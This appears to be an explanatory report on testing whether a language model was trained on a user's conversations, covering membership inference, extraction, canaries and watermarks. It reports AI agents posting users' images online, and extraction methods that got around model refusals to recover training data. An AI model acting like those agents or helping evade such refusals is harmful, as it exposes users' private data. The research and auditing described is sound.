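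Testers could allow for base rates if they knew the false positive rate. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue from three premises that testers can't know this rate for a large commercial model. (This is a different team from the one behind Min-K%++.)

A user who wants to convince a judge that a model trained on their text has to show that the test would rarely flag the text if the model hadn't trained on it. Zhang and colleagues make this precise with a thought experiment. A developer collects its training data, including the user's text, and flips a coin. It removes the text if the coin lands heads and keeps it otherwise, then trains the model. The false positive rate is the chance that the test flags the text after heads. The text is fixed, and the chance comes from the randomness of training.

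The second premise is that nobody can measure the false positive rate, the chance that a test flags a model that wasn't trained on the text. If the company used the text, there is no otherwise identical model trained without it to test. An outsider can't train one because the rest of the training data and the training method are secret. Even an outsider who had both would need many expensive training runs to estimate the rate.

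The third premise is that the available substitutes are unsound. They all use the one existing model to score many other texts, but the tester needs scores from many models for a single text.

The most common substitute for a control group is a set of texts that appeared after the developer finished collecting its data. The model can't have trained on them, but they differ from older texts in subject and style. Even if they matched perfectly, their false positive rate could be wrong for a particular text, because a model can behave unusually on that text. Suppose half of all models trained without the text have a loss of 0 on it and the other half a loss of 1, while every control text has a loss of 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 has no false positives in the control group, but it wrongly flags this text for half of those models. The example is artificial, but Hayes and colleagues found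 that many verdicts flip when only the random seed changes.

Some researchers narrow the gap in time by taking suspected texts from the month before the model's cutoff date and control texts from the month after. This helps only people whose text dates from the month before the cutoff. Cutoff dates are also unreliable, and OpenAI acknowledges that its training data may include later material. A developer may also have last collected a website a year before the cutoff, in which case none of the suspected texts from that site were in the training data.

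Maini and colleagues suggested that a newspaper could compare a published article with earlier drafts that it never released. But a final version is usually more polished than a draft, which could lower the loss by itself, and publishing an article also changes what other people write.

Zhang and colleagues use Harry Potter to show how a test can wrongly flag text that a model never trained on. Suppose J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne, and a developer removes every passage of the books from its training data. The model will very likely still have a lower loss on the real text than on a copy with the name changed to Leo Osborne, because it trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia pages about Harry Potter. To measure the false positive rate properly, someone would have to change the name across the whole web and train the model again.

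Zhang and colleagues accept three other kinds of evidence: random strings that the owner planted in the text, a statistical watermark in its wording, and long passages that the model reproduces word for word. The owner chooses the strings or watermark at random with known odds, and can therefore calculate the false positive rate. A long verbatim passage is so unlikely to be a coincidence that the exact rate hardly matters.

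### Classifiers that never query the model

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed how much the choice of non-members can distort results. The paper tested whether simple programs could tell members from non-members in eight published benchmarks without using the model. Such programs can't detect training, so on a fair benchmark they should do no better than guessing.

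| Benchmark | Measure | Best published test | Program without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members caught at a 5% false positive rate | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal ArXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| ArXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Members caught at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| ArXiv, one month against the next | Members caught at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
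| LAION-MI (image captions) | Members caught at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members caught at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

In WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and the non-members are pages about events after the start of 2023. A program that only looked for dates in the text identified 52.3% of the members, more than the best membership test did. A classifier that counted words identified nearly all of them. Hallinan and colleagues built one of their Wikipedia sets the same way.

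Other clues were harder to foresee. Project Gutenberg had changed the ending of its web links from ".htm" to ".html", which helped show when it had added a book. In the captions, only members contained a certain kind of blank space, because the non-members had gone through translation software that never produces it. Scientific papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain the term "GPT-4" or a formatting command for a conference with a deadline that month.

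Some of the margins are tiny, and the comparison is slightly uneven because Das and colleagues trained their word-counting programs on labeled examples from each benchmark, while many membership scores use no labels. The published tests may therefore still detect something, but the results show that a good score on these benchmarks is no evidence of detecting training. Shi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by deliberately mismatching their own benchmark.

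### Uses that need less than proof

A false positive rate that nobody can bound may still be low, and many decisions don't require proof. Zhang and colleagues accept membership tests in research where the researcher controls the training data, and as a filter before a more careful check. In the example with 1% members, only 9% of flagged conversations are members, which is far too few to support an accusation. But checking the 109 flagged conversations will find 10 members, while checking 109 at random would find about one. If a regulator could make a company search its logs, a filter like this would save a lot of work.

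The second premise is also false for smaller training runs. A law firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own conversations can repeat the fine-tuning several times with one conversation left out and count how often the test wrongly flags that conversation.

Unsuitable control texts are a problem even when little is at stake. Suppose a user only wants to decide which of two chatbots to trust and runs the same test on both models. If one model is better at medical vocabulary, its maker will seem more likely to have trained on chat logs. The user doesn't need a precise answer, but the test could implicate the wrong company.

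### What is different about chats

The chatbot writes about half of a conversation, and most membership scores tend to misclassify machine-written text as training data. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) measured this with GPT-Neo in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*. They first compared Wikipedia passages from the model's training data with human-written passages that were not in it (non-members). They then replaced the non-members with passages that language models had written from the same first 30 tokens.

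Plain loss had an AUC of 0.66 when humans wrote the non-members and 0.20 when Llama 3.1 wrote them. An AUC of 0.20 means that 80% of the time, a machine-written passage looked more like a member than a real member did. When GPT-Neo itself wrote the text, the AUC of Min-K%++ fell to 0.02. The effect was weaker for scientific papers, where text by GPT-3.5 lowered the AUC of plain loss from 0.78 to 0.61.

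The zlib score's AUC stayed above 0.5 in every case, and Naseh and Mireshghallah call the score more robust. But on Wikipedia its AUC rose from 0.62 with human text to as much as 0.96 with machine-written text. Machine writing seems to affect this score too, in the opposite direction, so on a conversation it might label replies as not trained on when the company did train on them.

The effect could be stronger in a chat log, because the replies usually come from an earlier model by the same company, which probably trained the newer model on much of the same data. This is an inference, since the experiment included neither conversations nor successive versions of one chatbot. If it is right, a fair control group would need replies from the same earlier model to similar prompts, and the company may have retired that model.

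Recent conversations with the model being tested could be a bad control group. Suppose a user tests a new model on last year's chats and uses this month's chats with it as controls. The model can't have trained on this month's chats, but it wrote the replies in them, so they may look like training data and hide real training on last year's chats.

Testing only the user's messages avoids much of this, but reasoning alone again suggests two further problems. First, the same material may have reached the model by another route. A mathematician might discuss a proof with a chatbot in March and post the paper in June, before the company collects web pages in September. The model could then have a low loss on the March conversation even if the company never trained on its chat logs. If a co-author posted the paper, the user may not know about the public copy. Failed attempts and clumsy first wordings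 that never left the chat make better test material.

False positives also occur because people ask similar things. Thousands of students may paste the same homework question into a chatbot. If the company trained on some of their conversations, its model will have a low loss on all of them. A student whose conversation the company left out would get a false positive, even though the company did train on other students' conversations.

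### Correcting a poor control group

Statisticians have long had to compare groups that differ in more than one way. Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, apply their methods to membership. Training models with and without randomly chosen texts is like a randomized medical trial. Testing a finished model is like an observational study, in which the patients who took a drug may have been healthier to begin with. The usual remedy is to give more weight to the controls that most resemble the treated group:

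weight of a control text = π ÷ (1 − π)

Here π is a text-only classifier's estimate of the probability that the text belongs to the member group. A control text with a π of 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with a π of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.25.

Even and colleagues fine-tuned a small Pythia model on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration and used titles from the second Trump administration as the control group. Plain loss separated the two groups with an AUC above 0.95. After reweighting, the AUC fell to about 0.6, close to the result with randomly held-out Biden titles as the control group, so nearly all of the apparent success had come from the change of president.

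Reweighting can't help if no control text resembles the suspected texts. In *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining*, Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) try to predict the scores that suitable control texts would have had. They turn each text into a list of numbers that summarizes its content. They then learn from the available non-members how the membership score depends on this summary, and apply that relationship to the members' summaries.

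Yang and colleagues give two conditions under which the prediction fails. The members may lie outside the range of the control texts, or texts with the same summary may have different scores for a reason the summary leaves out. To allow for both, they predict the scores of some control texts from others, measure the error, and subtract the error they expect from the final result.

Both conditions will probably be hard to meet with chats. Strangers' coding questions don't cover the range of one person's medical history, and a summary of the content may not record whether a chatbot wrote the text or whether a copy exists on the web. Both teams also worked with known members, so using suspected conversations instead would be a further, untested step.

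*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a correction by using the order of training. For a copy of the model saved partway through training, the texts already used are members, and the texts still to come are non-members from the same source. Outsiders can use this method only on open models with published data and saved copies, such as Pythia and OLMo. The company behind a commercial chatbot could use it privately.

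### Synthetic control groups

Zhao and colleagues, who had seen a pooled test give a false positive on a blogger's posts, propose generating the control group with a language model. They cut the suspected texts into pieces of at most 64 tokens and train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on some of them. They split each remaining piece in two and have this model write a new ending for the first part. The real endings serve as the suspected texts and the generated ones as the control group. A classifier could barely tell the two apart (AUC 0.52). When they used GPT-4 paraphrases instead, the AUC was 0.99, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover".

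Even a small difference between real and synthetic endings can cause a false accusation, so Zhao and colleagues train two classifiers to tell them apart. One uses only the text, while the other also uses membership scores from the model under test. If the scores clearly improve the classification, they conclude that the model was trained on the real endings.

This corrected the error with the blogger. The p-value was 0.01 for posts that the model had trained on and 0.13 for posts that it hadn't. On 16 parts of the Pile, p-values were at most 0.04 for members and at least 0.06 for non-members, so a threshold of 0.05 classified every set correctly. But the margin is thin, and four of the 16 non-member sets would have been false positives at 0.1, the threshold that Maini and colleagues used for dataset inference.

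Naseh and Mireshghallah warn against synthetic controls because machine-written text looks like training data. The text-only classifier is meant to measure the difference between real and synthetic text. Zhao and colleagues also restrict their formula so that a low loss on the synthetic endings can't count as evidence of training. With these precautions, the remaining errors are probably more often missed detections than false accusations.

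A synthetic ending can imitate a user's style, but nobody has published it. If the user's real words later appeared in a paper, the model may have a lower loss on them for that reason alone, and the result would look like evidence of training on the chats. The Harry Potter objection still applies. The method also needs token probabilities and a lot of text. Zhao and colleagues used 2,000 pieces, or up to 128,000 tokens, for the comparison and more pieces to train the generator.

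### Conversations the company promised not to use

A chat user could also take real control texts from an account that has opted out of training, or from a business account. None of these studies tried such a control group, so its merits can only be judged by reasoning.

A control group would work best if the user planned it in advance. The user would keep two accounts of the same kind, one that allows training and one that has opted out, and flip a coin before each conversation to choose between them. The two groups of conversations would then differ only by chance in subject, style and date, and the same chatbot would write the replies in both. If some of the material later appeared on the web, both groups would be affected about equally.

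The tester could then shuffle the labels of the two groups many times and count how often a random division produces a score gap at least as large as the real one. This gives a false positive rate based on the coin flips that formed the two groups, which is the kind of bound Zhang and colleagues ask for.

The test would need many conversations. Suppose a score has an AUC of 0.60 for a single conversation, the scores are independent and follow bell curves, and the company trained on every conversation in the first account. At a 1% false positive rate, the test would detect the training about 30% of the time with 50 conversations in each account, and about 90% of the time with 200. The user would also need token probabilities.

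Several things could hide real training. The company might train on the opted-out account by mistake, or the user might press thumbs-up in that account, which lets some companies train on the conversation despite the opt-out. If the user discusses the same project in both accounts, training on one group would also lower the loss on the other. A negative result could therefore mean that the company trained on neither group or on both.

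Most people will think of this only afterwards, when they can no longer assign conversations at random. They could compare conversations from before and after they opted out, but people often opt out because they are about to discuss something private. Comparing a personal account that allows training with a business account that doesn't has a similar flaw if the owner uses the first for recipes and the second for contracts. In both cases the two groups differ in subject, and the everyday questions in the group that allows training would have a lower loss even if the company had never trained on them.

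## When a model repeats a conversation

If a newer model writes out a long private message word for word, the company behind it almost certainly trained on a copy. Researchers use the term "extraction" for getting a model to output text from its training data. Extraction requires only the model's replies, so anyone with an account can try it. A long match needs no control group because coincidence is very unlikely.

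The chance that a model reproduces a passage by luck depends on the text. Suppose a model that never trained on a passage would have a loss of 4.5 bits per token on it, as in the example of the message about Odile. Over 50 tokens that adds up to 225 bits, so the model would write the passage by luck about once in 10^68 attempts. With a loss of 1, it would do so about once in 10^15 attempts. A software licence or a company email disclaimer might have a loss of only 0.2. The odds are then about one in 1,000, and someone who tries a few thousand times should expect a match. Reproducing a random 40-character API key is therefore better evidence of training than reproducing half a page of legal boilerplate.

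Researchers often require a match of 50 tokens. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) give evidence that accidental matches are shorter than that. They measured accidental overlap in news articles newer than the largest public training sets. Excluding direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe. They also discarded repetitive output such as lists of numbers.

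Failing to extract a text is very weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. According to Nasr and colleagues, many language models can complete only about 1% of their training data when given the preceding 50 tokens or so. If a user thinks there is a 50% chance that the company trained on a conversation, and a test that detects 1% of the conversations used in training finds nothing, the chance falls to about 49.7%.

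### The chance of success in many attempts

The standard extraction test prompts the model with the first half of a text, takes the most probable token at every step, and checks whether the single resulting continuation matches the real second half. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this test can miss. In one example, a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters got the first 36 tokens right but ranked the correct next token second, so the rest of the continuation diverged from the original text. When tokens were instead sampled at random according to the model's probabilities, it had a 16.2% chance of producing all 50 tokens correctly.

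They therefore define extraction by probability. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 83% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

At 0.1% per attempt, it takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of success.

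A tester with token probabilities doesn't need to repeat anything, because p is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the second half. For a continuation of k tokens, with the loss in bits,

p = 2^(−k × loss)

This explains why a membership score can detect training on a text that is impossible to extract. Suppose training on a conversation lowers the model's loss on a 50-token passage from 3.0 to 2.9 bits per token. The passage becomes 32 times as probable, but p rises only from 2^−150 to 2^−145, which is still too low for the model to write the passage in practice. For p to reach 0.1%, the loss has to fall to about 0.2.

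A membership score measures how much training changed the model's loss on a text, while extraction depends on the final loss. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, who ran the LiRA tests with 128 reference models, compared the two on the same texts and found no correlation. So a negative result on one test is no reason to dismiss a positive result on the other.

The 2024 experiments also show that the standard test misses many texts a model can reproduce. The researchers took 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of Pythia's training data, and gave Pythia models the first 50 tokens of each to see whether they would produce the next 50. In the standard test, which makes one attempt at the most probable continuation, the 2.8-billion-parameter model completed 1.3% of the emails and the 12-billion-parameter model completed 3.1%. With very many random attempts, the figures rose to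 9.0% and 16.1%.

With that many attempts, a model might also produce text it never trained on. To check, the researchers ran the same test on 10,000 emails from outside the training data. Given 500,000 attempts per email, the smaller model had at least a 90% chance of writing the real continuation for 4.4% of the Enron emails and 0.3% of the others. The other emails came from a collection for testing spam filters, so they aren't perfectly comparable to Enron's business mail. Because the model could reproduce a few emails it hadn't trained on, a match found after hundreds of thousands of attempts is better evidence of training if the passage is hard to guess.

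### Extraction from commercial chatbots

Nasr and colleagues recovered over 10,000 training examples from ChatGPT, using the GPT-3.5 Turbo model, for about $200. With ordinary prompts, the model seemed to output almost none of its training data. The researchers found a prompt that made it stop answering like a chatbot and produce text in the style of ordinary web pages, and it then output training data at 150 times the previous rate. They reported the flaw to OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. The prompt did not work on any other commercial model they tried.

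"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" tested whether ChatGPT would repeat text from its training data. OpenAI doesn't publish that data, so the paper compared ChatGPT's output with nine terabytes of public web text and counted a passage only if it appeared there. If ChatGPT had written out somebody's private conversation, the search would have found no match. Only the person who had the conversation, or OpenAI, could have recognized it. The total number of matches therefore doesn't show whether ChatGPT could repeat private conversations.

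Extraction remained possible despite later safeguards. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) developed two more methods that undo a model's training as an assistant, and used them to recover thousands of training examples (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*).

In August and September 2025, a team went after whole books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and asked them to continue. If a reply reproduced at least 60% of the expected continuation in one unbroken run, they kept asking for more, without supplying any more of the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers first had to get around refusals by trying many altered versions of the request. They counted only passages with at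 least 100 matching words, apart from small gaps. For the first Harry Potter book, they got these results:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

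The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. Harry Potter is also an extreme case, since most of the other attempts recovered 10% of the book or less. The companies have since released newer models.

Two of the thirteen older books and one control book are more instructive for someone with a private text. None of the four models could continue the opening of the control, a novel published on 31 July 2025, after their cutoff dates. But they all failed on *The Duchess War* too, a 2012 romance in Books3, a collection that many developers have used for training. The test therefore gave the same result for a book the models can't have trained on and one they may well have. GPT-4.1 continued *A Game of Thrones* with the right characters and scene, but its output had no verbatim passage long enough to count. If a chatbot did this with an unpublished story, the author would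 probably recognize the story at once but have no verbatim match as evidence.

A refusal also isn't evidence that a text was absent from the training data. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of Harry Potter's first chapter, but the team could recover more passages by restarting at later chapters. The model sometimes refused a request and then complied with the same request after a delay.

### Post-training data and matches in meaning

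Models see books and web pages mostly during pre-training, but conversations may well enter later. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied those later stages in *Extracting alignment data in open models*. During post-training, an assistant learns that a certain marker opens the user's turn. The researchers gave the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 only the formatting up to that marker and let it continue. It wrote a question a user might ask, then answered it. They repeated this a million times and searched the 939,000 supervised fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each output.

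Matching by wording found almost nothing. In one case, the model generated an arithmetic problem with the same numbers and worked solution as a training example, but different wrong answers in its multiple-choice list. The wording of the two problems had a similarity of 0.70, well below the usual threshold of 0.9. So the researchers compared meanings instead, using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The two problems then had a similarity of 0.99, above the threshold of 0.95 that the researchers had picked after reading examples. They estimate that matching by wording misses at least nine-tenths of the training data that a model repeats.

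That is the relevant number for the developer of a secret training set, since a competitor could train on the near-copies just as well. For a user who wants to show that a conversation was in the data, a match in meaning is much weaker evidence than a match in wording. Thousands of arithmetic problems resemble one another, and with 939,000 examples, even a newly invented problem may closely resemble one of them. The tester would also need a control group of similar texts that the developer left out, to measure how often the output comes equally close to those.

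The reinforcement learning experiment is harder to explain, because reinforcement learning doesn't directly reward a model for predicting the question. Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained this way on questions and answers, yet Barbero and colleagues found a number of the training questions word for word among 100,000 of its outputs. Many training questions had also become more probable than they were before reinforcement learning, in some cases rising from about 10^−11 to 10^−5. The researchers don't know why. If the effect extends beyond maths problems, a prompt that a company used only for reinforcement learning could leave more of its wording in the model than one would expect from the method.

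An ordinary ChatGPT user can't use this approach directly, because OpenAI's software inserts the markers. Barbero and colleagues think it might be possible to imitate the markers, but they tested only open models.

### Texts seen once or twice

Very little of this evidence is about text that a model trained on only once or twice. Popular books exist in many copies, and other pages often quote them. The ChatGPT examples had public copies by design. Even the Enron emails probably repeat a lot of text, since people quote earlier messages when they reply. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues found that extraction rates rise when a phone number occurs more often in the training data.

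The best measurement of the number of passes comes from small fine-tuning sets. For *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs*, researchers fine-tuned several models on 1,000 texts, or about 660 pages. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a text and generated the next 50 tokens 20 times. They then picked the continuation whose loss had fallen most, relative to the same model before fine-tuning. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the pick was exactly right for this share of the texts:

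| Passes over the data | Texts extracted |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1 in 7 |
| 3 | about half |
| 4 | about 9 in 10 |

Membership was much easier to establish. Comparing the losses before and after a single pass of fine-tuning identified about 95% of the members at a 1% false positive rate.

If the law firm from the earlier example trains a model on its conversations for three or four passes, anyone who can query the model could recover its clients' words. That person may not need to know much of the text. A patient's name at the top of a medical record, for example, could be enough. After two passes, and with only the first two tokens of a text as a prompt, the larger models had a better than one-in-ten chance of writing the next 25 tokens correctly for nearly 30% of the texts.

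By contrast, most conversations that a large chatbot company trains on once or twice probably can't be extracted from the finished model at all, though a few unusual ones might be. The same researchers found that pre-trained models gave very low probabilities to the real continuations of their training texts. For post-training, the closest comparison may be OLMo 2, whose developers trained it on each WildChat conversation twice, among hundreds of thousands of other examples. Barbero and colleagues found that the model reproduced some examples far better than others. It did best with those that resembled earlier training data or occurred in several versions, and a one-off conversation about a family illness does neither.

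### Repeating a text that was removed

A model can also complete a text that its developer took out of the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every document, and in about 152,000 cases it wrote the next 25 correctly. Then they deleted every exact copy of those 50-token passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages.

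The share fell to about 1% when the researchers removed every stretch of text that had even five consecutive tokens in common with a passage. They checked a random sample of the remaining passages and found that the training data still contained near-copies of each one, which differed just enough to escape deletion. Under the strictest rule, more of the remaining passages were patterns that any competent model could continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had creatively arrived at somebody's wording.

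The result weakens the case for extraction less than it may seem to, because in most of these cases the model had effectively trained on the passage. The passages were also short, and many were probably easy to guess. *Train Once, Answer All*, a 2025 study that tried to repeat the experiment with a small OLMo 2 model, reports that the texts completed this way were especially often software licences and other boilerplate.

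A user can guard against the remaining risk by choosing a long passage full of arbitrary detail. The user can also give the passage's opening to a model released before the conversation. If the older model also completes it, the passage is either predictable or available somewhere else.

A second experiment is more relevant to rewritten conversations. Liu and colleagues took texts of about 1,000 characters that were too recent for the models to have trained on. They made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, for instance by replacing about half of the tokens with random ones, in different places each time. After fine-tuning on the damaged copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete one of the originals word for word. So if a developer turned one conversation into fifty exercises that each kept different parts of the wording, the model might be able to reproduce the original,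 even though a search of the training data for the whole text would find nothing. But if a name is masked in every copy, the model can't learn it from them.

### Leaks that exposed private data

The best-known case of a chatbot repeating private messages is Iruda, which the South Korean company Scatter Lab released in December 2020. Within weeks, people noticed replies containing what looked like real names, addresses and bank details. Scatter Lab also ran Science of Love, an app that gave dating advice based on couples' messages from the chat service KakaoTalk. The company acknowledged it had built Iruda with those messages.

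In April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. The app's terms had mentioned developing new services, but the commission ruled that this did not amount to consent and fined the company 103.3 million won, or about $92,000.

Iruda picked its replies from a database of about 100 million real sentences written by women in their twenties, so it could quote a private message that occurred only once without having memorized it. A chatbot that generates its replies token by token is much less likely to do so. The odd replies raised suspicion, but only the company's admission and the regulator's investigation established whose messages it had used.

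OpenAI's image leak of September 2026 also involved stored data. The company disclosed 53 cases in which its AI agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites under unlisted links. According to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, the agents had sent out data from OpenAI's internal training and testing systems, and the images came from users who had not opted out of training. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, adds that the agents had access to the images because OpenAI uses anonymized user data in part of its training process.

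This is direct evidence that particular users' images had reached the systems where OpenAI trains and tests its models. No membership score has shown the same for any ChatGPT conversation. It doesn't establish that a released model learned anything from the images. The agents passed on files they had been given access to, and OpenAI has not said publicly which images it used for training and which for testing. It also declined to say whether the images showed real people. Because OpenAI removes identifying details before using such data, it may have difficulty notifying the people affected.

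## Markers planted in conversations beforehand

A user who prepares can create the control group that ordinary conversations lack. Before chatting, the user generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random, pastes it into their conversations and keeps the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, the user computes its loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks the strings from lowest to highest loss.

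If the company never trained on the conversations, the random choice of which string to plant can't have affected the model. The model may find some strings easier to predict than others, but each of the 1,000 candidates was equally likely to be planted. The planted string therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking as the easiest to predict, whatever the model. Zhang and colleagues accept planted strings as evidence because this false positive rate is known.

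The p-value is the rank divided by the number of strings, so a planted string in 12th place has a p-value of 0.012. With several planted strings, each picked from its own list, weaker results can add up. Suppose the user plants m strings and counts a hit whenever one ranks in the top share q of its list. The chance of at least h hits by luck is

p = Σ C(m, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(m−k), for k from h to m

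If 6 of 20 planted strings rank in the top tenth of their lists, the p-value is about 0.011. This holds even if all 20 conversations are about the same software bug, because the user made a separate random draw for each one. This is an advantage over pooled membership scores.

The user should choose m, q and the significance threshold before looking at the results. Depositing the full list with a third party beforehand prevents the objection that the user picked the alternatives afterwards. The string must not appear anywhere else, or the model could have learned it from a public copy. The user also needs the model's token probabilities for text of their own choosing, which chatbots do not show.

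Choosing the string at random sets the false positive rate but doesn't make the test sensitive. If training on the string has too little effect on the model, the string could rank anywhere in the list, and the user won't learn whether the chats were used.

### Canaries and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *The Secret Sharer* and called a planted string a canary. In one experiment, they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a model on it. Of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, the planted one had the lowest total surprise, at 14.63 bits. The next lowest, at 18.56 bits, differed from it by one digit.

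They measured memorization by a canary's exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank)

A canary that ranks first among a billion strings has an exposure of about 30. Exposure is the rank test's p-value on a logarithmic scale, since p = 2^(−exposure). Ranking a billion strings is slow, so the tester can rank the canary against a random sample instead, or fit a curve to the sample's scores and extrapolate. Extrapolating is faster for very high exposures, but the p-value then depends on the curve having the right shape.

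Google used the test on Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on the emails of millions of users. The researchers planted canaries between 1 and 10,000 times among about a billion word sequences. The rarest canaries had negligible exposure, and even 10,000 copies produced an exposure of only 10. This reassured Google, because an exposure of 10 is far too low for anyone to extract the canary. For a user trying to show that training took place, the same exposure would give a p-value of about 0.001, but few people would write the same phrase in 10,000 emails.

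Far fewer copies are enough in a small training set. A translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs memorized a canary completely after four insertions.

### How many copies a marker needs

*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) adapts canaries for use by authors, who add the same random string to every document in a collection before publishing it. In small models, detection improved with the number of marked documents up to about 200, but little after that. Longer strings also worked better, because an average over more tokens varies less by chance.

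Wei and colleagues tested the idea on BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Their markers were hashes, nearly random strings that programs compute from data. Programmers had pasted many of them into posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which was part of BLOOM's training data. At a false positive rate of 5%, reliable detection took about 90 occurrences of a hash. Some hashes of 128 characters stood out clearly after only 12. Two others occurred often but gave weak results, because the copies were all in one document. A marker spread over many conversations should therefore be easier to detect than one repeated in a single conversation.

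Wei and colleagues found that markers get weaker as the training data grows. BLOOM was trained on 341 billion tokens. If only a marker's share of the data mattered, a marker would need roughly 4,000 copies to be detected in a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Larger models memorize markers better, so the number needed could be much lower.

*Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) tested markers in a model that memorizes little, with 1.3 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens of training data. The researchers inserted passages written by another language model, which they called traps, at random places in books. The model was trained on the marked books twice. The AUCs below are for the best of three scores, the one that compares the model's loss with a second model's.

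| Length of trap | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Traps with stranger wording were easier to detect. For the longest traps with the most copies, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for predictable passages to 0.8 for surprising ones.

Even with an AUC of 0.748, a planted trap would rank, on average, about a quarter of the way down its list. If the scores follow bell curves, a tester would need about 15 traps, each with 1,000 copies, to detect training 90% of the time at a 1% false positive rate. That comes to 1.5 million tokens of traps, far more than most users could hide in their chats.

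### Rewritten messages instead of strings

A random string looks odd, and people may not want one in everything they write. STAMP, described by Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, uses whole rewrites. A language model rewrites each document several times, and each time a different secret key nudges its choice of words. The author publishes one version and keeps the rest private. For each document, the tester later computes

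difference = perplexity of the public version − average perplexity of the private versions

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. If the model trained on the public versions, they should have lower perplexity on average than the other versions, and a paired t-test checks whether they do. Comparing versions of the same document removes the variation between easy and difficult subjects that obscures many membership scores.

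Rastogi and colleagues continued training a model with 1 billion parameters on 6.7 billion tokens, including rewritten questions from four benchmarks. Each question appeared once, and each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the data. The p-values from their test, STAMP, were all below 0.001, while ordinary membership scores for single texts did no better than guessing. For 44 posts from a newsletter, STAMP's p-value was 0.0024.

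STAMP's false positive rate can be higher than its p-values imply. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, applied it 1,000 times to models that had not trained on the marked texts, with new keys each time. At a threshold of 0.05, up to 15.8% of the tests were positive. A model may assign higher probability to the words that one key favors, and if the author uses that key for the whole collection, this bias shifts every document's result in the same direction.

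Randomizing each document separately would fix this. Suppose software writes five versions of every message and sends one at random. If the model wasn't trained on the messages, the sent version will have the lowest loss about one time in five, or about 120 times in 600 messages. If it has the lowest loss 150 times, the p-value is about 0.002, regardless of any assumptions about the model.

### Markers that show up in replies

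Huang and colleagues propose a marker that a tester can detect from the model's replies. They pick 250 pairs of fairly common words at random and have a language model edit the texts so that the two words of a pair occur together more often. For example, the edit to one question added "people" and "planet" without changing its meaning.

The tester later asks the suspected model to write thousands of questions and counts how often each pair of words appears together in them. Suppose 2% of all possible pairs appear unusually often. A random set of 250 pairs should contain about five of those. If the secret set of 250 contains 14, the p-value is below 0.001.

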